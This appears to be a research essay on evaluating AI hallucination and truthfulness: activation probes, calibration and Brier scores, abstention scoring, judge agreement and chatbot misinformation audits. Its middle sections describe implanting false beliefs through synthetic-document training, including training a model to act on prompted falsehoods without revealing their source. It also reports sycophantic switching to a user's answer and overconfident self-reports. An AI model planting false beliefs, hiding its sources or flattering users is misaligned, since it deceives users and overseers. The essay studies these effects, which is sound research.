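In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that separated true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the method on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, also in 2023, had more success with directions in a model's activations that distinguished true from false statements across topics. They could also make a model treat a false statement as true by altering its activations, which is some evidence that the model uses the information these directions capture.

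Poulis and colleagues found that how well probes handle negation depends on the layer. Probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. A researcher who chose layer 7 and tested only affirmative sentences would wrongly conclude that the probe detected truth almost perfectly. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well. For arithmetic and counting items in a list, probes became accurate only at later layers.

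Two other studies seem to disagree about how general truth directions are. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared probes on seven datasets and found that most failed on the others, even after training on a mixture of tasks. But in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. The results may differ partly because the first study tested whether probes could tell if a model's own answers were right, and a model that has miscalculated may have no internal sign of the error. The second study relied mainly on ready-made statements.

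In the second study, researchers also asked a model science and mathematics questions twice, and the second time the user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance at detecting the switch, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A user who announces that Trump won in 2020 could prompt the same kind of switch, and a probe trained on city facts might then fail to distinguish a model that holds the claim from one that is going along with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together, including this one, did well, so the information was present in the model, but the researchers needed examples of this behavior to find it.

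The direction that works on the widest range of statements may be one that the model hardly uses. When the researchers pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the most general direction made its performance slightly worse.

### True, widely accepted or marked as true

All these probes learned from human-chosen labels. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that the labeled statements have to be settled, which rules out examples such as "humans have free will". But on settled statements, "true" coincides with "accepted by scientists", with "believed by most Westerners" and usually with what a paid rater would mark as true. A probe that had learned any of these would pass the same tests. They can differ on disputed claims, which researchers leave out. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that its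 own probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts. If a probe scores "Biden won in 2020" as true, the model may represent the claim as true or only as the mainstream view.

One way to separate these would be to invent elections. Suppose a researcher writes a news archive for a fictional island where Ames ran against Brandt. The archive contains the tally sheets from every polling station and opinion polls on who the islanders think won. The researcher trains a model on the archive, and graders then reward it for naming one of the candidates. With many such islands, the researcher can vary the tally sheets, the polls and the rewards independently. A probe trained on ordinary facts then scores the sentence "Ames won".

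| Tally sheets show | Most islanders think | Graders reward | If "Ames won" scores as true, the probe follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames won | Brandt won | "Brandt won" | The records |
| Brandt won | Ames won | "Brandt won" | Public opinion |
| Brandt won | Brandt won | "Ames won" | The graders |

The archives would have to contain "Ames won" and "Brandt won" equally often, because otherwise the score might only reflect the more common phrase. A clear result would then show whether the model distinguishes what the records support from what people think, which is what matters for the 2020 election. It would not show whether the model distinguishes the truth from the best evidence in its training text, because the tally sheets are part of that text too.

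Sturgeon and colleagues ran a partial version of this comparison with historical figures. They wrote false statements that a figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Charles Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. This holds truth fixed while belief varies. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures. On the probe's scale, where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, the false statements the figures would have believed scored 0.43 after training. Training had added only 0.05, so they scored about 0.38 before it. That may be because the probe partly measures how many people have accepted a claim, or because a discarded scientific theory is more plausible than a sentence that puts a city in the wrong country.

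A probe with only two labels must also label every statement true or false, even if the model treats it as neither. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe with a third label, "neither", and tested it on 16 models. They found a distinct internal signal for the third group, but their examples for that group were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A model's training data contains nothing about Staakess but a great deal about both sides of the 2020 dispute, so it isn't clear that a contested claim would produce the same signal.

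### Implanting a false fact on purpose

Before researchers can check a probe on an ordinary model, they have to guess what the model holds true. They can avoid some of this guessing by teaching a model a falsehood. Wang and colleagues did so by training models on synthetic documents, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply such falsehoods take hold. They chose 24 false facts of varying plausibility. For each one, they had language models describe a world in which the fact is true and then write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result, usually one fact at a time.

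Researchers trained models on false claims, then tested whether the models treated those claims as true. To measure generality, they gave the models tasks that depended on a claim without mentioning it. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for an oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To measure robustness, they told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to criticize a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against it over four turns. Another language model judged the answers, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones.

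Most of the facts passed these tests. The trained models used them in indirect tasks and often tried to persuade their opponent in the debates. Reasoning before answering made little difference. When Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The false facts that contradict basic knowledge took hold much less firmly. After learning that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law), a model applied the false law to physics problems. But when asked to criticize a text containing the law, it identified the law as false. So there is no simple answer to whether the model believed the law. On most measures, the probability the original model gave to the false version explained about 60% of the variation in how well that version took hold across the 24 facts.

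Slocum and colleagues also compared models trained on a false fact with models given a persuasive system prompt that asserted it. The prompt also changed answers to indirect questions, but the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference, because it scored most of the false facts as true in both cases, apart from the most absurd ones. A probe reading of "true" is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief.

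For a stricter probe, they then implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and searched for any direction that separated true from false across all subjects.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No, in every case |
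| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three cases out of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection by the probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a fact. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that wording.

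Some of the documents carried a warning that they were false. The warnings made the model less likely to treat the absurd claims as true but made little difference to the plausible ones. This suggests that a model could come to believe a plausible falsehood from text that labels it as false, although a one-line warning is not the same as a news report that explains what is wrong with a claim. By contrast, when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, the false fact didn't persist once they removed the prompt. A model can evidently learn to pretend that a claim is true without coming to rely on it.

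In the newest of these experiments, Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) trained a single model to adopt whatever false fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the original Qwen3 8B succeeded 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000. However, the trained model gave up the false fact under pressure more often than models trained on a single fact.

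Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms appeared strongly when the original model processed a false fact, but in the newly trained model, a false fact in the tag gave results much like those for a true one. In a further stage of training, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but they warn that the scores are harder to trust because the training had targeted what they were measuring.

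Whether a model defends a claim when challenged also doesn't always show whether it represents the claim as true. Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After an intensive form of character training, Llama 3.3 70B defended its character's false beliefs 62% of the time, but the probe score for those beliefs rose by only 0.12. Training that makes a model broadly misaligned led it to defend false claims slightly less often, 56% of the time, but raised the probe score for falsehoods about historical atrocities by more, 0.28.

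### Does the model hold that the Earth is flat?

One test for a model that outputs "The Earth is flat" is to ask it for the distance from Sydney to Santiago. On a globe it is about 11,300 km. On the map that many flat-Earthers use, with the North Pole at the center and Antarctica around the rim, it is roughly 25,700 km at the same scale. If the model gives the first figure, or writes route-planning software that uses the Earth's radius, it outputs the claim without relying on it. The evidence that it treats the claim as true would be much stronger if it gave the second figure, kept giving it when questioned with no role or instruction in the prompt, and showed no internal sign of treating the claim as false. The gravity experiment suggests that even deliberate training would probably produce a model that uses the flat Earth in some answers and the globe in others.

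A model could more easily adopt the claim that Trump won in 2020, because it concerns a conceivable past event. But Biden's presidency appears throughout recent training text, so the claim may conflict with more of what a model has learned than a claim about a golfer's career decision does. A useful test is to ask what another hand count in Georgia would find. If a model repeats the claim that Trump won but predicts that the count would favor Biden again, it isn't using the claim to make that prediction.

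Some consequences of a claim would be unfair tests of whether a model treats it as true. The US Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice, so a person who thinks that Trump was rightly elected in both 2016 and 2020 ought to doubt that he could lawfully be elected in 2024. Many people who think he rightly won both elections don't seem to draw that conclusion, and we don't usually conclude that they never believed it. The judge should ask a range of questions, some close to the claim and some further away. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. Their political shift faded on more distant questions but still affected later tasks.

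Anyone could have asked Grok such questions in November 2025, while the version that endorsed Trump's victory was still available. Probing it would have required its activations, which chatbot users can't see.

A false claim that a model treats as true is still a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention the model's internal state. If we called it a mistaken belief instead, as we would with a person, the label would depend on tests that often only the developer can run. It makes more sense to label the error by the reference standard and record separately whether the model appears to treat the claim as true. The word "hallucination" fits worst when a model internally registers a claim as false and outputs it anyway, which is closer to acting or lying.

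Recording separately whether the model treats the claim as true helps whoever has to correct the model. If the model says that the Earth is flat only because of a role or a system prompt, changing the prompt may be enough. If it treats the claim as true, arguing with it may fail, as it did in most of the debates that Slocum and colleagues staged, and the developer may have to retrain it.

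## Scoring confidence against the truth and against consensus

To decide whether a model's confidence in a claim it keeps repeating is justified, a judge can compare that confidence with how often such claims turn out to be true, or with how many people accept them. The two comparisons usually agree, because most of what informed people accept is true. They differ when experts share a mistake, or when much of the public rejects something that the evidence has settled.

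### One wrong answer at 90%

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the statements it makes with confidence p, a share p are true:

P(Y = 1 | confidence = p) = p, for every p,

where Y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, credit this condition to the statistician A. P. Dawid, who proposed it in 1982.

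Calibration concerns the share of statements that are true at each confidence level, so a single statement can violate it only if the model's confidence is exactly 100% or 0%. Suppose a model is 90% sure that voter registration closes on 12 October, and the real date is 5 October. A calibrated model gets an average of one in ten statements wrong at that level, and ten independent statements will include at least one error about 65% of the time. So if Grok had put 90% on Trump's victory in 2020, the claim would still have been false, but that one error would not have proved Grok miscalibrated.

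Miscalibration is much easier to detect across many statements. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model put a probability on each and then tried to solve them. The researchers excluded problems that were already solved or not clearly stated, which left 87.

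| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The last row shows one failure at 90%, which is almost no evidence by itself. Across the whole table, the stated chances add up to about 54 solutions, but the model found nine. If the chances had been right and the problems independent, the probability of a result that low would have been about 10⁻²⁴. Some of the problems called for similar proofs, so the real probability is higher, but the model was overconfident in every row. Its stated chances still carried some information, since a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time.

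Researchers often condense such a table into the expected calibration error, the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of statements in each row. Here it is 51 percentage points. A low value doesn't guarantee good answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong has no calibration error if it gives every answer 0% confidence. The same confidence would give a model that is always right the largest possible error.

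### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids part of this problem by scoring every statement separately. If a model states probability p, its score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and a model's overall score is the average. Suppose statements of some kind are true with probability q. The expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

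The second term doesn't depend on p, so the model does best by stating p = q. Statisticians call this scoring rule proper because neither overstating nor understating confidence improves the expected score.

ChatGPT's Brier score on the conjectures was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by putting 50% on every one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, where random guessing at 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

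A model can get a good Brier score by answering more questions correctly, as well as by accurately estimating how likely its answers are to be right. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for first place even though it was underconfident on all four types of question in the test.

Some reports give only the confidence of a model's wrong answers, which isn't enough to show overconfidence. A calibrated model that answered a thousand questions at 90% confidence would still get about a hundred wrong, all with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, found that 72% of 167 wrong answers came with a stated confidence of about 80 or more out of 100. It also found that the models routinely claimed 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often than that, which is better evidence of overconfidence.

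### When 97% of experts are wrong

Suppose 97% of the experts in a field accept a claim. One model gives the claim a probability of 0.97 and another gives it 0.60. The judge can score both models against the truth with the Brier score, or against the consensus by squaring the difference between each model's probability and the share of experts who accept the claim.

| Score (lower is better) | Model at 0.97 | Model at 0.60 |
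|---|---|---|
| Against the truth, if the claim is false | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Against the truth, if the claim is true | 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Against the experts' share, in either case | 0 | 0.14 |

If the claim is true, the first model, which matched the experts exactly, scores better by both methods. If the claim is false, that model gets by far the worse Brier score. A model that put 97% on the Exponential Time Hypothesis in September 2026 would have been in that position. The score against consensus is the same whether the claim is true or false, so it can't show that the experts were wrong.

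The reversal doesn't show that the second model had the better policy, just as one failure at 90% confidence doesn't show miscalibration. The second model may doubt everything experts say. Over many claims with 97% expert support, always giving 0.60 scores better than always giving 0.97 only if fewer than 78.5% of the claims are true, the midpoint of the two. If 97% are true, the first model, at 0.97, has an average Brier score of 0.03, and the second, at 0.60, has 0.17. Following experts then gives a low Brier score, but we know this only because somebody checked whether the claims were true.

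The share of experts who accept a claim also differs from how sure they are. If 97 out of 100 experts accept a claim, they might each think it 70% likely or be practically certain of it. A model that matched its confidence to the share would report 0.97 in both cases.

Consensus among the general public can differ from the truth even where the evidence is clear. In the December 2023 poll, 62% of American adults called Biden's 2020 win legitimate. If we treat that as the share who accept that Biden won, a model that gives his victory a probability of 0.62 scores 0 against the public and 0.14 against the truth. A model that gives it 0.999 scores about 0.14 against the public and almost 0 against the truth.

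### Matching how sure the experts are

Measuring calibration to expert consensus requires a record of how confident experts are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) provides one by labeling its findings from "low" to "very high confidence", based on the evidence and on how far scientists agree. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) hid the labels on 300 sentences from IPCC reports and asked models to supply them.

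Without web search, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the correct confidence label from four options 48.7% of the time. Three college-educated people who were not climate scientists were right 36.2% of the time. Most models overestimated climate scientists' confidence, especially for findings labeled "low" or "medium", and letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason longer made it overestimate more. A model can therefore agree with scientists on what is probably true and still overstate how sure the scientists are.

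With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute this to better access to evidence, but the IPCC reports are online with their confidence labels, so the model may sometimes have found the exact sentence it was asked about. Looking up the label is a good way to report a consensus, but it doesn't show that the model can estimate one that nobody has written down. The test also doesn't measure whether the scientists' confidence was justified.

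### Rewarding "I don't know"

Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, so guessing can raise a model's score but not lower it. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made more than three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model how the scoring works. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

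p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues misprints this as 2.) A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75% it can expect 0, the same as for abstaining, and at 60% it can expect to lose 0.6 points. Applying this penalty to the SimpleQA figures gives −0.46 points per question for GPT-5-mini and −2.10 for o4-mini, which reverses their order. Neither model knew about the penalty, however.

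The same team also gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the rule in advance. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions.

Scores improved when each model wrote two answers and abstained if the answers conflicted. At t = 0.5, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. Like semantic entropy, this check misses errors that a model repeats, and those can be common. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1's most common answer was right only 52% of the time even when at least 80% of its samples agreed.

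A model that abstains often may be responding to the prompt's wording rather than to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

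Training on the rule didn't reliably solve the problem. Moon trained one model with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.3. It should have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. A version trained on four thresholds did change its answer rate in the right direction. These models are much smaller than the ones behind commercial chatbots.

### When the answer key is in dispute

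Both the Brier score and the abstention rule need someone to say which answers are right. The conjectures had no answer key when the model made its predictions, but a computer could check any proof the model produced. Still, the researchers rejected two correct proofs because the proofs exploited gaps in the written questions, which had left out some conditions.

Ordinary answer keys contain errors too. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) examined 50 cases in which their method for detecting conflicts between sources disagreed with the key. In 28 of them, the disagreement came from a problem in the key, such as an outdated answer or a human annotator's mistake.

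A disputed key does more damage, because it changes what the scoring rule teaches. Suppose a model is certain that Biden won in 2020 and the threshold is 0.75. The answer "Biden" earns 1 point from a grader who uses the certified result and loses 3 from one who thinks Trump won. If a share g of graders use the certified result, the expected score is

g − 3(1 − g) = 4g − 3,

which is positive only if g is above 0.75. The threshold now applies to agreement among the graders, although the designers meant it to apply to the evidence. If the graders resembled the public in the 2023 poll, with 62% marking "Biden" right and everyone else marking it wrong, answering would lose about half a point on average. Training would then push the model towards "I don't know", or towards a referral to the official results like the one Google's AI Mode gave, since an abstention scores 0 with either key. A rule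 that was meant to reward honesty about uncertainty would reward silence about anything that a quarter of the graders deny.

Using only the certified result avoids this. The recounts and court rulings justify that choice, rather than the scoring rule. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) makes a similar, more general point. An evaluator can check whether an answer stays within an approved body of evidence, but this check can pass false answers and reject correct ones. People, rather than the model, have to decide what counts as evidence.

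Nobody has an answer key for the origin of COVID-19, so an evaluator can either drop the question or give credit only to answers that leave it open. The second option scores whether a response fits the state of the evidence rather than whether it is correct.

### Scoring restraint separately from correctness

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) presents a test based on that difference. Its 3,000 questions concern invented people and places, events after a model's training data ends, very obscure facts, and documents with the relevant detail blacked out. A model should decline to answer many of them. The overall score gives 30% weight to how often a model declines or hedges, 45% to how often it avoids an unqualified false answer, and 25% to the calibration of its unqualified answers.

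Across 14 models, the score ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet. Models that declined or hedged more often weren't always better calibrated. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28% of the questions but had the second-best calibration score, 0.63 out of 1. Gemma 4 31B did so on 57% and had the worst, 0.26.

The weights favor caution, which Şenol and colleagues acknowledge is a value judgment. A model that hedged on almost everything would score at least about 0.75. This is less of a problem when the questions were chosen because models are unlikely to know the answers, but it would be serious on a test that included settled questions such as the shape of the Earth. The four categories also leave out contested questions. A model may recognize that it has no information about an invented town, yet fail to recognize that its information about COVID-19 doesn't settle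 a disputed question about it.

The method from Liu, Halfaker and colleagues addresses contested questions more directly. It splits a response into separate claims and checks each one against every document the model was given. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. On 100 questions with conflicting search results, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, about half the claims from GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B were in conflict. Asking the models for balanced answers made little difference, and the strongest such instruction made Qwen3's result slightly worse.

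Lower scores count as better, which makes sense when the documents are about equally credible. But suppose a search returns nine astronomy pages and one flat-Earth page. The pages conflict over "The Earth is round" but not over "Some sources describe the Earth as round and others as flat", because each page supports part of the second sentence. The second sentence therefore gets the better score. Another version of the score accounts for the balance of documents and gives the first sentence only a small penalty of 0.1, but it still counts pages without considering their quality or whether they copied one another.

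### Should a model report the distribution of opinion?

One response to disputed questions is to make the model reflect the range of opinion. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues used the term "distributional pluralism" for a model that gives different answers at the same rates as a chosen population. Each user may then get just one answer, and on a factual question some users will get a false one. A more modest version has the model describe the distribution, for example by saying that 62% of adults in a given poll took one view. This is a claim about opinion, which a judge can check against the poll.

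The case for reporting opinion is strongest where people agree on the facts and differ in their values. Whether every state should let all its citizens vote by post depends partly on how much weight someone gives to convenience, cost and public trust. A model that always gives the same verdict may be presenting the preferences of its developer or its raters as the answer. If it describes how a named group divides, and why, users learn something true and can make up their own minds. Majority support doesn't make the policy right, though, and the result depends on whether the model reports the views of one state, the whole country or the world.

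On factual questions, the proposal leads to false balance. If someone asks who won the 2020 presidential election and the model replies only that 62% of adults consider Biden's win legitimate, the reply may be accurate, but it treats a settled question as a matter of opinion. Scoring a model's own confidence against public opinion is worse, because it rewards the model for matching popular errors. If a rumor raised the share of people who think Trump won from 30% to 45%, with no change in the votes, the model would have to become more confident that he won to keep its score.

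A defender of the proposal could use expert opinion instead. That removes most of the false balance about the shape of the Earth and the election, since nearly all astronomers and election officials agree. It still rewards mistakes that the experts share, and someone has to decide who counts as an expert. Even so, when a question is open, a survey of experts may be the best information available. A judge can check whether a model that puts 77% on a natural origin for COVID-19 matches the 2024 survey of scientists, but can't give it a Brier score until someone establishes where the virus came from.

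## Measuring how far the verdict depends on the judge

To find out how far the result depends on the person applying the answer key, researchers have several judges label the same answers separately and count how often the labels match. The raw percentage can mislead when hallucinations are rare, because a judge who approves every answer without reading it will still agree with a careful colleague most of the time.

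Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the share of answers on which two judges agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

Suppose two judges label 100 statements from a chatbot. Each flags 15 as hallucinations, and they agree on 90 of the 100 labels. If each had flagged 15 at random, both would flag a given statement 0.15² = 2.25% of the time and both would pass it 0.85² = 72.25% of the time, so chance would produce 74.5% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A judge who passed all 100 statements would agree with either of them on 85, but kappa would be 0.

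Now suppose 80 of the statements are about settled matters, such as the shape of the Earth, and 20 are about matters such as whether the 2020 election was fair.

| Statements | Both flag | Both pass | Judges disagree | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 settled | 4 | 74 | 2 | 97.5% | 0.79 |
| 20 disputed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 60% | 0.20 |
| All 100 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 90% | 0.61 |

The disputed statements make up a fifth of the total but account for eight of the ten disagreements. On these statements, the judges agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, which the pooled figure of 0.61 does not show.

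Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the judges had flagged half of the settled statements and still disagreed on only two, their kappa would have been 0.95 instead of 0.79. The 20 disputed statements are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range around their kappa of 0.20 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so a researcher who wants to know how judges handle disputed claims needs many more of them.

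### Agreement with a key in hand

Judges can agree almost perfectly when the answers have been verified beforehand. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for programs that detect hallucinations in Arabic. One of its two datasets has 827 questions with verified answers and supporting evidence. Two annotators labeled 17 models' responses to these questions, with a kappa of 0.94 to 0.98 depending on the model. On the other dataset, annotators reached 0.92 on whether an answer was hallucinated and 0.80 on the detailed type of error.

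The first dataset included only questions that had passed a filter for clarity and factual validity, which probably removed many that would have divided the annotators. Some verdicts also depended on the answer key. One question asks in which year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, and a model answered 1945. Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus, so the answer counts as hallucinated. A judge given only the year would have accepted it. The task was much harder for programs without the key. The winning program on new questions gave a hallucinated answer a higher hallucination score than a correct one about 77% of the time, although the rules excluded large models and web search.

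Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, gave their annotators shorter reference answers and also let them search the web when the reference didn't settle a detail. Three small models each answered 300 questions from three public datasets. One annotator labeled all 900 answers, and another labeled 300 of them. They agreed on 271 of the 300, for a kappa of 0.81.

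Agreement was lowest on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Kappa was 0.69 there, compared with 0.80 and 0.83 on the other two datasets. This would be expected if popular falsehoods are harder to judge, but the estimate for TruthfulQA could plausibly be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.82. Many of the TruthfulQA answers also broke off mid-sentence because the models had reached a length limit, which probably made them harder to label.

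The definition of a hallucination made a much larger difference. Valjakka and colleagues had seven models label the same 900 answers under two rules. The faithfulness rule followed the older sense of "hallucination" and counted any claim that the reference answer didn't support. Under the correctness rule, the claim had to contradict the reference or be false in some specific, checkable detail. If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris, the capital of France" is a hallucination only under the faithfulness rule.

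GPT-5.4 labeled 297 of one model's 300 answers as hallucinations using the faithfulness rule, while the human annotator labeled 153 using the correctness rule. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.02. When GPT-5.4 used the correctness rule instead, kappa rose to 0.62, and on the other two models' answers it rose from 0.31 and 0.24 to 0.78 and 0.77. Claude Opus 4.7's labels were already close to the human labels under the faithfulness rule, with a kappa of about 0.7, perhaps because it applied that rule loosely.

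Two teams could therefore report hallucination rates of 99% and 51% for the same answers while each applied its own definition correctly. But most of the disagreement disappeared once GPT-5.4 had the human annotator's definition.

### Why studies of fact-checkers disagree

Two studies have measured how often professional fact-checkers agree with each other. In 2018 Chloe Lim compared the ratings of two American fact-checkers, PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. They seldom checked the same statement. When they did, they agreed well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, where the ratings are "Half True" or "Mostly False". In 2023 Sian Lee and colleagues found much closer agreement between Snopes and PolitiFact. They collected 22,349 articles from the two sites and identified 749 claims that both had checked. After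 adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, they found only one conflicting verdict.

Both results can be right, because the researchers compared different material and counted agreement differently. Politicians often say things that are literally true but suggest something false, and a fact-checker has to decide how much to lower the rating for that. Snopes became known for checking rumors and hoaxes, and claims that two organizations both choose to check are likely to include many that are simply false. Adjusting for small differences in ratings also removes disagreements of the kind Lim counted. If one fact-checker rates a claim "false" and the other "mostly false", their ratings differ, but they agree that the claim shouldn't be believed.

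All three organizations would give the same verdict on "Trump won in 2020." "Officials changed the voting rules shortly before the 2020 election" is true of several states, but one fact-checker might rate it true while another rates it lower because it hints at fraud. A sample with many claims like the second will make fact-checkers look unreliable, just as the disputed statements made the two judges look unreliable in the worked case.

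### NewsGuard's audits of chatbots

No measure of agreement can test an auditor's choice of which false claims to use. NewsGuard, which also rates the reliability of news sites, runs the best-known audits of this kind. In its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts pick ten claims from the company's catalog of "provably false" ones and put each to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. They label each reply a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. A reply that repeats the claim with only a caveat counts as misinformation.

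According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the audit again in May, but its public summary gives no rate.

These figures don't show how often ordinary users get false answers. A chatbot that complied with every malicious request and handled everything else correctly would score 33%. Each claim also supplies a tenth of the prompts, so a few tricky claims can change the rate substantially. The rate of false answers rose between 2024 and 2025, but non-responses fell from 31% to zero, so debunks must also have risen, from 51% to 65%.

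In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33% of answers. The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, five of them from NewsGuard's report. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they report that only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported the false claims. They fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

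NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts by saying that some people do use chatbots that way. It also argues that repeating the test later will give different results, because companies update their models and new debunks appear online. Both points are fair, but if timing matters that much, outsiders can't check the rate by repeating the test, which makes it more important that they can see the original prompts and answers.

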